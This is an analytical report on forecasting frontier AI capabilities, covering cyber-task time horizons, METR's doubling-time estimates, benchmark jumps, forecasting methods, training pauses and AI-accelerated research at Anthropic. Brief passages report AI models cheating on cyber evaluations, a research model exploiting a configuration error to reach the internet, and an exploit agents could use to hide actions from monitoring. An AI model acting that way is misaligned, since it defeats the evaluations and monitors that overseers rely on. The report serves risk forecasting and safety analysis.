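AISI also measures time horizons on a suite of smaller, self-contained cyber tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or breaking into a website. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, based on models since late 2024. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then came in well above even the faster trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or part of a new one, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

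The February estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model is left out. The horizons of the newest models are much less certain, because the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. Both models failed too rarely on long tasks to show the task length at which their success rates would start to fall. The task lengths are also uncertain, since only a little over a third come from timing human experts and the rest are expert estimates.

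AISI limits each of these tasks to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the budget on its ranges, to keep results comparable over time. Without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. A fixed limit holds newer models back more than older ones, because newer models make better use of a large budget, so it can distort the trend in horizons as well as their level. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising such limits changed how fast the frontier appeared to move. Success rates rose by up to 25% across the study's seven benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

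In July 2026, AISI also reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Undetected cheating could inflate horizons like these.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research group, made a separate estimate using 291 tasks, and ten offensive security professionals helped establish how long the tasks take people. Clark (2026) quotes the group's doubling times in *Import AI 452* as 9.8 months for models since 2019 and 5.7 months for models since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines.

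| Estimate | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 1.7 times |
| AISI, February 2026, models since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 2.4 times |
| Lyptus, models since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 1.5 times |
| Lyptus, models since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 2.1 times |

The token budget made a large difference in the Lyptus study as well. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when it had 10 million tokens instead of two million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, this increase equals ten months of progress, with no change to the model. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study, says the larger budget was used to rerun tasks that the model had failed.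 The model would probably have solved a few of those on a second attempt even with the old budget, so some of the increase may have come from the retry.

Combining separate studies into one trend can create an apparent jump in capability. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes a June 2025 study in which the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes. Comparing that with Lyptus's three hours would suggest a thirtyfold gain in about nine months, but Lyptus's own trend implies roughly a threefold gain over the same period. Peters lists single-shot evaluations among the earlier study's limitations, and such differences in method could explain much of the gap.

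### Exploiting flaws, finding them and avoiding detection

Mythos made a clear jump in writing exploits, the code an attacker uses to take advantage of a software flaw after finding it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into a cyber-only version of Epoch's index. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

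Earlier comparisons had made GPT-5.5 and Mythos look equal. In one, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests, UK AI Security Institute* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos 68.6% on AISI's expert-level tasks, a difference within the margin of error. Epoch says the models looked equal partly because tests were close to saturation and partly because some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos that was about as good as GPT-5.5.

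The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to organisations that used Mythos to secure their software, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos, which found one more low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch concludes that Mythos was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them may be mostly fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

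In the autumn, Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the tests, compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its FrontierCyber suite contains 226 challenges on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34 on the same version of the suite.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
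| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels seem to be only a rough guide, since Sol did no worse on Hard challenges than on Easy ones. The overall gain is still large. Astra also found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including a database system and a browser's JavaScript engine. On a separate benchmark of multi-stage attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. Astra is the first model OpenAI has classed as Critical for cyber capability under its safety framework.

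Evasion hardly changed, with Sol succeeding on 51% of Irregular's evasion tasks and Astra on 52%. AISI's ranges barely test this skill because they have no defenders for a model to avoid. Progress may therefore be smaller on defended networks than on undefended ones. Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

The size of the jump also depends on the benchmark. The programmer Simon Willison compared figures from OpenAI's launch, in which Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench against 78.5% for Sol, and 42.4% on ExploitGym against 30.3%. The ExploitGym paper estimates that only 60 to 70% of the benchmark's vulnerabilities permit a full exploit under the default settings, so Astra may be closer to the ceiling there than its score suggests.

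### A broad index close to its trend

The frontier score on the ECI rose from 157.9 on 5 March 2026 to 167 on 3 September, a gain of about nine points. At the usual rate of 14 to 15 points a year, it would have risen by 7 to 7.5. The extra two points or so equal less than two months of ordinary progress. Epoch's trend line, extended back from November, gives an expected score of about 165.3 for early September. Astra's 167 was less than two points above that, and a step change would require a gap of about six.

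A large gain in one field can be hard to see in an index that covers many. Suppose an index averages ten fields equally, and each normally gains seven points in six months. If nine fields gain seven points and the tenth gains 27, the index rises nine points, only two above trend, even though the tenth field has made almost two years of progress. Epoch fits a statistical model instead of taking a simple average, but a gain confined to one field is still diluted in the combined score. Mythos, for example, was roughly on trend for the industry on the overall index but seven months ahead on the cyber index.

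A test score can also leap without any special progress in its field. Models of test performance often use a logistic curve,

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(C − D))),

where C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the test and k is how steeply the score rises with ability. Suppose a model scores 10% and its ability then rises by nine points. If k is 0.1, its new score is about 21%. If k is 0.3, it is about 62%. Steep curves are typical of tests whose problems are all about equally hard, because a model that can solve one of them can usually solve most of the others.

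A nine-point gain in ability would raise a model's ARC-AGI-3 score from 0.50% to 62.7% only if the test's slope, k, were about 0.64. Either the test is extremely steep, or Astra improved at this kind of game by more than its overall ability would suggest. We can't tell which from the two scores alone.

A forecast of the broad index is therefore a poor guide to any particular dangerous skill. A researcher worried about cyberattacks needs a trend in models' skill at cyberattacks. On a test where scores rise quickly once they start to rise, a score just above the minimum can be an early warning.

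### Where progress was slow

Researchers at MIT studied about 3,000 text-based work tasks, using 17,000 evaluations by people who do such work. Clark quotes their finding that frontier models had a 70% success rate on one-minute tasks in the second quarter of 2024 and on one-hour tasks in the third quarter of 2025, a sixtyfold increase in task length.

The success rates rose more gradually. In 2024 the models succeeded on about half of the tasks that took three to four hours. A logistic curve through the two points for that year gives a success rate of about 55% on one-hour tasks, which then rose to 70% over 15 months, or about one percentage point a month. Because success falls so gradually with task length in this study, a small improvement in the success rate lengthens the horizon a lot. The MIT researchers describe the pattern as a rising tide, with gains on many tasks at once, and they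 still consider the pace substantial. Their data end a year before Astra, so the researchers can't rule out faster progress since then.

Signs of progress are weaker in AI developers' own work. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Naam reads OpenAI's results on its real research tasks as flat. This is one writer's interpretation of one company's figures, though the models Epoch tried on its own office work in November also fell short.

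Businesses have adopted AI slowly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census question. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40% of large companies were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

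Slow adoption is weak evidence that the models have stalled, because companies can be slow to find uses for them. Clark also describes an experiment by INSEAD and Harvard Business School researchers with 515 start-ups, all of which had access to the same models. Firms that learned how others had reorganised their work around AI found 44% more uses for it and earned 1.9 times the revenue of the control group.

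The one randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with biology laboratory work used models from mid-2025 and found no significant improvement in how many novices completed the whole workflow. As of October 2026, nobody appeared to have published a repeat with 2026 models. The trial is a useful baseline, but it can't show whether the risk has since grown, and safety researchers shouldn't treat it as a result about Astra or Mythos.

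| Measure | Interval | Gain | Comparability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | March to September 2026 | 0.50% to 62.7% | Like-for-like harness | Clear jump on this test |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | September 2026 | 99.9%, with no March baseline | Different harness from the March score | Shows what Astra can do with its own memory features |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | May to September 2026 | 48% to 97.6% | Epoch corrected the problems in June | Real progress, but the size of the jump is unclear |
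| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected set | June to September 2026 | About 88% to 97.6% | Same problem set | About four problems, close to the ceiling |
| 32-step network attack | February to May 2026 | Completions from 0 to 3, then 6, in 10 attempts | Same range and budget; few attempts and no defenders | Large gain, imprecisely measured |
| Cyber-only index | April 2026 | About seven months ahead of trend | About fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing | Step up in exploit writing |
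| FrontierCyber | Summer to September 2026 | 34 to 86 of 226 challenges | Same version of the suite | Large gain, none on Elite challenges |
| Lyptus horizon for GPT-5.3 Codex | Same model | 3.1 to 10.5 hours | Five times the token budget | Effect of budget, not a new capability |
| ECI frontier | March to September 2026 | 157.9 to 167 | Many benchmarks on one scale | Slightly above trend, within normal scatter |
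| Evasion tasks | Summer to September 2026 | 51% to 52% | Same suite | Flat |
| AI use by US firms | Eight months | 18% to 22% | Same survey question | Slow growth |
| Novices' laboratory work | Mid-2025 only | Unknown | No repeat with newer models | No evidence either way on recent change |

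## Projecting capability six months ahead

A capability projection extends a measured trend from an existing model. The forecaster chooses the starting model, a measure, a growth rate, a range of uncertainty and a ceiling above which the measure stops working. METR made all of these choices publicly in November 2025, when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to estimate an upper limit on what OpenAI's models could do by the following spring.

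METR resampled its task data many times. Each time, it re-estimated the model's time horizon and how fast OpenAI's horizons had been growing, then extended the trend line forward. For each future date, it took the value that only 2.5% of these lines exceeded, which gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed that most other methods would give less than 20 hours, so it used 20 hours as its cautious limit.

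Later results are hard to compare with this forecast. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026, above METR's worst case but below its cautious limit. But the forecast covered only OpenAI's models, and in January METR changed its task suite, which raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%. The same increase would raise the worst case to about 21 hours.

### Start from the best internal model

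A developer can use a model for research, or lose control of it, before releasing it. Forecasts of these risks should therefore start from the most capable internal model.

METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic identified three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express, Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. Model 2 had therefore been finished for at least three months when METR published on 5 November. Claude Fable 5.2 came out four days later and could be one of the three, but the codenames aren't enough to tell. METR also listed an unreleased model from 2022, so an internal model doesn't always lead to a release.

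Outsiders rarely get this much detail, but they can estimate the gap from other dates. An outside tester's access date gives a minimum, because the developer must have the model by then. METR, for example, received an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 15 days before the public release. A knowledge cutoff gives a rough maximum, because a developer can't finish pre-training before the last text in the training data exists. Fable 5.2 has a June cutoff, so its maximum is between four and five months. Before OpenAI told it anything about the gap, METR assumed 60 days.

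If the gap is L days and capability doubles every D days, the best internal model's horizon is about 2^(L/D) times the best public one's. With a four-month doubling time, a 60-day gap multiplies the horizon by 1.4, and a 97-day gap, the minimum for Model 2, multiplies it by 1.7. Forecasters who already have a measurement of the internal model should leave out this adjustment, because it would count the gap twice.

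The gap between training and release also makes part of the forecast easier. If developers release models about three months after training them, the models they will release in the next three months already exist, and only the second half of a six-month forecast depends on future training. Announcements, system cards and outside testers' reports may then be better evidence about the next release than a trend line.

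Published measurements can be out of date too. METR tested Mythos in March and added it to its chart on 8 May. As of early September, METR had not published a horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and it warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. Companies may also get more out of the same model than outsiders can. Zvi quotes Peter Wildeford's claim that companies run their models with about 10,000 times more compute than ordinary users do. That number is a loose guess, but a horizon measured with modest compute could well understate what a developer can do with its own model.

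### Choose a measure and a doubling time

The measure should be as close as possible to the ability that matters. Time horizons suit questions about long software and research tasks. METR compared horizons in nine benchmarks covering areas such as mathematics, robotics and computer use, and reported that they grew at generally similar rates but differed greatly in absolute level. A forecaster can therefore take a growth rate from another field more safely than a starting value.

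METR's series for software tasks now covers three years of frontier models on its current suite:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
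| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first five values come from January 2026, before METR corrected its curve-fitting mistake, so the values for the newer of those models are somewhat too high.

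If growth is exponential, the projection is

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/D),

where h₀ is the starting horizon, t is the time ahead and D is the doubling time. With a doubling time of four months, six months is one and a half doublings, and the horizon grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8.

The estimate of D depends on which models the forecaster includes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The 131-day estimate has a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, but METR gives none for the 89-day estimate, which is based on fewer models. One unusual model affects an estimate less when the record is long, but recent models are a better guide if reasoning models changed the pace.

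| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Models since 2024, current suite | 4.1 times |
| 4 months | Faster recent trend that METR discussed in its original paper | 2.8 times |
| 131 days | Models since 2023, current suite | 2.6 times |
| 207 days | Roughly the seven months METR first reported for 2019 to 2025 | 1.8 times |

The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. Since 2024 it has been 89 days on METR's current suite, compared with 109 days on the previous one. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, making the trend steeper. For the same models, a six-month forecast gives growth of 4.1 times with the new doubling time and 3.2 times with the old one.

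The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises roughly linearly instead of doubling, so a forecaster projects it by adding points. Extending Epoch AI's trend line from 168.0 in mid-November 2026 gives 175 in mid-May 2027. That seven-point gain is slightly smaller than the difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

### Work out the range and the ceiling

Over six months, uncertainty about current capability can matter more than uncertainty about growth. The top of the interval for Opus 4.5 is 4.3 times the bottom, while switching from the slowest doubling time in the table above to the fastest changes a six-month forecast by a factor of only 2.2. Short-range forecasters therefore gain more from better measurements of today's models than from a better theory of long-run growth. Over two years, the same switch in doubling time changes the forecast by a factor of about 26.

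However, the intervals overstate the uncertainty in comparisons between models. METR says the errors in its estimates are strongly correlated, since much of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the suite. A suite that is too easy, for example, inflates the estimates for both the old model and the new one. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that the next model will have about three times the horizon of the current one without knowing precisely how many hours either horizon is.

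The longest tasks are the weakest part of METR's measurements. In the January 2026 suite, 31 tasks took people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the task's true length. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR's best guess is that correcting for this would cut those models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

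The estimated horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. For Opus 4.6, reasonable alternatives changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. When METR tested how well each curve predicted groups of tasks left out of the fit, the version that gave every model the same slope did best, which suggests that fitting a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information.

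To find the ceiling of its older suite, METR used a composite agent that did as well on each task as the best real model had. This agent had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes after METR removed seven problematic tasks. No single model could match it at the time, because it used whichever model had been luckiest on each task. The ceiling for the January 2026 suite is 16 hours.

Extending the line from Mythos at 16 hours in March 2026 to June 2027 gives about 205 hours, or roughly five working weeks, if the doubling time is four months. A doubling time of 207 days gives about 70 hours, and one of 89 days gives about 525. Even 70 hours is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite used to measure Mythos. A researcher can use these numbers to decide what length of task to build next, but they are weak evidence that a model will do a particular five-week job.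 She should redo the calculation once she has a starting value from a model measured on METR's newer, longer tasks.

Estimating risk from the length of benchmark tasks a model can complete also requires judging how well it would perform in the real world. METR treated its 2025 projection as a rough upper limit on real-world ability, because agents usually do worse in messy settings. It noted that agents able to solve hour-long programming challenges still made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

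### A backtest on Claude Mythos Preview

A forecaster can test the formula by pretending it is November 2025 and predicting what METR would measure in March 2026. At that time, Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon METR had measured, at 320 minutes. METR tested Mythos about 120 days later.

| Doubling time | Forecast from 320 minutes | Forecast if the start was 20% too high |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 13.6 hours | 10.9 hours |
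| 4 months | 10.6 hours | 8.4 hours |
| 131 days | 10.1 hours | 8.0 hours |
| 207 days | 8.0 hours | 6.4 hours |

The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the result as at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Every forecast was below the central estimate, but all the forecasts that start from 320 minutes, except the slowest, fall inside the interval.

The last column allows for the correction METR made between its Opus 4.5 and Mythos estimates. If the correction lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20%, only the 89-day forecast falls inside the interval, though the four-month forecast is outside it by only minutes.

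Growth from 320 minutes to 16 hours in 120 days implies a doubling time of 76 days at most. Two models are far too few to establish such a rate, and the interval for Mythos allows anything from 36 to 178 days even if the starting value is exact. Mythos may also have been an unusually large model. Still, Opus 4.6 was also above the fast trend in February, with a horizon of about 12 hours when an 89-day doubling time predicted roughly nine. Someone forecasting in late 2025 would have done best with the fastest trend METR had published and a range that extended well above it.

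In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher explains that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a record horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The researcher's forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative" a month after they were made. Mythos then reached at least 16 hours with nine months of the year left.

### Forecasting from several benchmarks

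When a new model has no measured time horizon, a forecaster can estimate one from its other scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto showed in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) that a few underlying abilities account for most of the differences between models' benchmark scores. The paper also showed that GPT-4's scores on simpler tests could predict how well it would do at agent tasks, in which a model acts over many steps.

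*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al., 2025) used models' release dates to predict a general ability score, then used that score to predict performance on particular agent benchmarks. It predicted that the best agents would score 87% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026. Anthropic had by then reported about 81% for Opus 4.5, so the forecast was a little high.

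Forecasters tried such methods on Mythos before METR published its result. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) combined benchmark results into a single ability score for each of 19 models and fitted a line relating that score to METR's time horizons. The line fitted to 14 recent models predicted 16 hours for Mythos. Todd's estimate of 40 hours used Anthropic's version of the ECI. *Over eight months of progress in two* converted the jump in the index into 2.86 doublings from Opus 4.6 to get 87 hours.

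Only the 87-hour estimate falls outside METR's interval. Donahue's estimate matches METR's figure of 16 hours, but METR gave that as a minimum, so the true value may be much higher. His line explained 97.7% of the variation among the 14 models, but almost any two measures that rise over time will correlate strongly. A better test would remove the shared trend and check whether one measure still predicts the other.

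The three estimates differ by a factor of more than five, although the model they forecast already existed and its developer had published other scores. Much of the disagreement is about how to convert one scale into another. This uncertainty adds to any uncertainty about future progress, so a forecaster who starts from converted scores needs a wider range than the plain formula gives.

### Asking experts

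Human forecasters can account for things a trend line leaves out, such as a new training method or a chip shortage, but they have a record of underestimating AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments) how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts put the chance at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In 2026, the institute said recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

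Specialists have made similar mistakes about AI's effect on research. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Zvi. METR's November estimate for Anthropic was about two.

Forecasts have also overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research within about two years. When its authors graded it in early 2026, they found that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By November, Zvi thought METR's findings at Anthropic were several months ahead of the scenario. The two judgements use different measures, so they don't prove that progress moved from behind the scenario to ahead of it. But anyone who cut their forecasts by a third after the early 2026 grading would probably have regretted it by autumn.

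Panels may be most useful for conditional questions. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey in which eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. At triple speed, each year would bring as much improvement as the three years from before ChatGPT to GPT-5. A researcher can use such estimates to decide which test results should make her revise her plans, even if nobody knows when those results will arrive. Eighteen people are too few to estimate the probabilities precisely.

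### Base rates of breakthroughs

Trend lines leave out rare discoveries that could make progress much faster. A forecaster can estimate the chance of another such discovery in the next six months from how often they have happened in the past. A 5% chance per year, for instance, is about a 2.5% chance in six months.

One forecaster used this approach in November 2025 to argue that AI research was very unlikely to be automated within six months. The best models then had a horizon of about two hours, while a dangerous system would need at least 2,000 hours, or a year of human work. That is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, which would take five years at one doubling every six months. Getting there in six months would require a doubling about every 18 days.

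The forecaster then looked for breakthroughs of that size. The transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, was probably worth 9 to 15 months of progress and took about two years to have its full effect. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, may have been worth more than five years, but only in that narrow field. The forecaster put the chance of an AlphaFold-sized advance at under 5% a year in any field where a computer can check the answers, and thought programming would be a harder problem than protein folding. From this, the forecaster estimated a less than 3% chance that AI research would be automated within six months.

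It didn't happen by May 2026. In November, METR reported that people still directed research at Anthropic and used AI mainly as an assistant, although there were some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. The 3% estimate was right in that sense, but an estimate of 15% would have been too. We would need many forecasts of the same kind to tell whether 3% was a good estimate.

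The assumption about ordinary progress was less accurate. At one doubling every six months, a two-hour horizon would have reached about three hours by March, but Mythos reached at least 16 hours. METR's change of suite explains some of the difference. Even so, horizons doubled more than twice between GPT-5's release in August and the test of Mythos in March, while the assumed rate implied a little over one doubling.

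A more basic objection is that a disaster may not require any single year-long task. A large cyberattack, for example, could consist of many shorter tasks that a model runs in parallel. In that case the real buffer is much smaller than a thousandfold, and the model's planning skill, its propensities and its access to unmonitored computers matter more than its time horizon.

One breakthrough can also make the next easier, particularly if it improves the models that help with research. If transformer-sized advances came independently and at random about once a decade, the chance of five in six months would be around three in a billion. That figure is too low because it ignores the effect of one advance on the next. Base rates are a useful check on dramatic predictions, but they are least reliable when the causes of progress are changing.

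### What could slow the next models

Developers may not be able to keep increasing reinforcement learning as quickly as they have since 2024. When it used only a small part of their training compute, even a large increase added little to the total. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a developer's training compute, a tenfold increase adds 9% to the total. If it takes 30%, a tenfold increase makes the total 3.7 times as large, which is about a year's growth in compute at the historical rate.

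For this reason, *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, predicted that time horizons would return to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027. Commenters thought that 80% horizons had already returned to a slower trend after o3, while 50% horizons had kept accelerating. They disagreed about whether this was a real slowdown or noise in the 50% estimates.

The predicted slowdown hadn't appeared by November. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing that would stop further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. But it was not confident in that conclusion and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times. It also studied only Anthropic, which redacted much of the evidence.

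Computing power could still become scarce. Todd noted in spring 2026 that the price of renting AI chips, which had historically fallen by about 30% a year, had risen by 30% in four months. Prices may have risen because models have become more useful, but higher prices also make large training runs and experiments more expensive. A developer that has just built a much larger model, as Anthropic seems to have done with Mythos, may not be able to afford another increase of the same size within six months.

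Even if progress returned to the slower trend tomorrow, with the horizon doubling every seven months instead of every four, the horizon would still grow by a factor of 1.8 in six months, compared with 2.8 at the faster rate. If the change came halfway through, the factor would be about 2.3.

Safety pauses have so far been too short to change these numbers much. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. That month, Anthropic also said it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

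OpenAI said it restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, ending its September pause, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet, which OpenAI said it had fixed.

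Outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research found more weaknesses, including an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. Another incident could therefore lead to another pause.

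An 11-day pause lowers a six-month forecast by about 6% if the doubling time is four months. Even that may be too much, since researchers can plan experiments and improve their tools while training is stopped. Halving the forecast would take a four-month pause with no catching up afterwards. Calls for a slowdown should lower the forecast even less until they change what companies do. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly appealed for slower progress in September, while METR was finding that his company had sped up.

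Outsiders may also learn about a restart late. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced it on 23 October, so a forecaster who relied on public statements would have assumed for three weeks that its most capable models were not improving. A delayed release can mislead in the same way, because internal models keep improving while the public record shows no progress.

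## Whether AI-assisted research is speeding up the trend

A projection with a fixed doubling time assumes that research continues at its usual pace. But AI developers now use their own models to write code, set up experiments and analyse results. If this speeds up their research, a line fitted to older models will underestimate the next ones.

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. At that pace, six months bring as much progress as 11.4 months used to. A forecaster has to decide how much to trust this figure, whether it applies to other developers, and whether the pace will keep rising.

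### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that the team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models.

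The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choices made in the analysis, such as which models to include and what distribution of task difficulty to assume. Other reasonable choices gave ratios from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fitted the data about equally well.

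An earlier estimate, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Outsiders who repeat the calculation with only public models should therefore expect a smaller number.

METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This is notable because METR considered a large acceleration unlikely in principle. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of METR's summary, explains that progress depends partly on growing compute and that good ideas become harder to find, so a large acceleration would require a large increase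 in some other input.

The table below converts these estimates into six-month forecasts. It starts from a 131-day doubling time for time horizons, which METR calculated from models released between 2023 and November 2025. Almost all of those models were released before the reported acceleration.

| Pace compared with the earlier period | Former progress gained in six months | Growth in time horizon |
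|---|---|---|
| 1 (no acceleration) | 6 months | 2.6 times |
| 1.3 (low end of METR's judgement) | 7.8 months | 3.5 times |
| 1.9 (METR's main index estimate) | 11.4 months | 6.3 times |
| 3 (high end of METR's judgement) | 18 months | 18 times |

The figures in the last column are correct only if horizons speed up as much as the index, which nobody has shown. At 1.9 times the old pace, the doubling time would fall to 69 days. Growth between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview implied a doubling time of at most 76 days, which is consistent with that, but Mythos's horizon was uncertain enough to be consistent with the old pace too.

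Forecasters who start from a faster recent trend shouldn't also multiply it by 1.9. A four-month doubling time measured partly on 2026 models already includes some of whatever acceleration has occurred, so they need to add only any further increase in pace.

### How much of the increase comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times (80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72).

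METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Other causes are harder to rule out. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Brinsa reports that the company's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration was due to AI. METR thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025, before AI became the main cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. That is less clear for hiring, since a company that keeps hiring faster can keep benefiting.

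One of the researchers interviewed said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now they try far more ideas. AI could plausibly speed up research this way, but only if there is enough computing power to run the extra experiments and some of the ideas work.

### What Anthropic redacted

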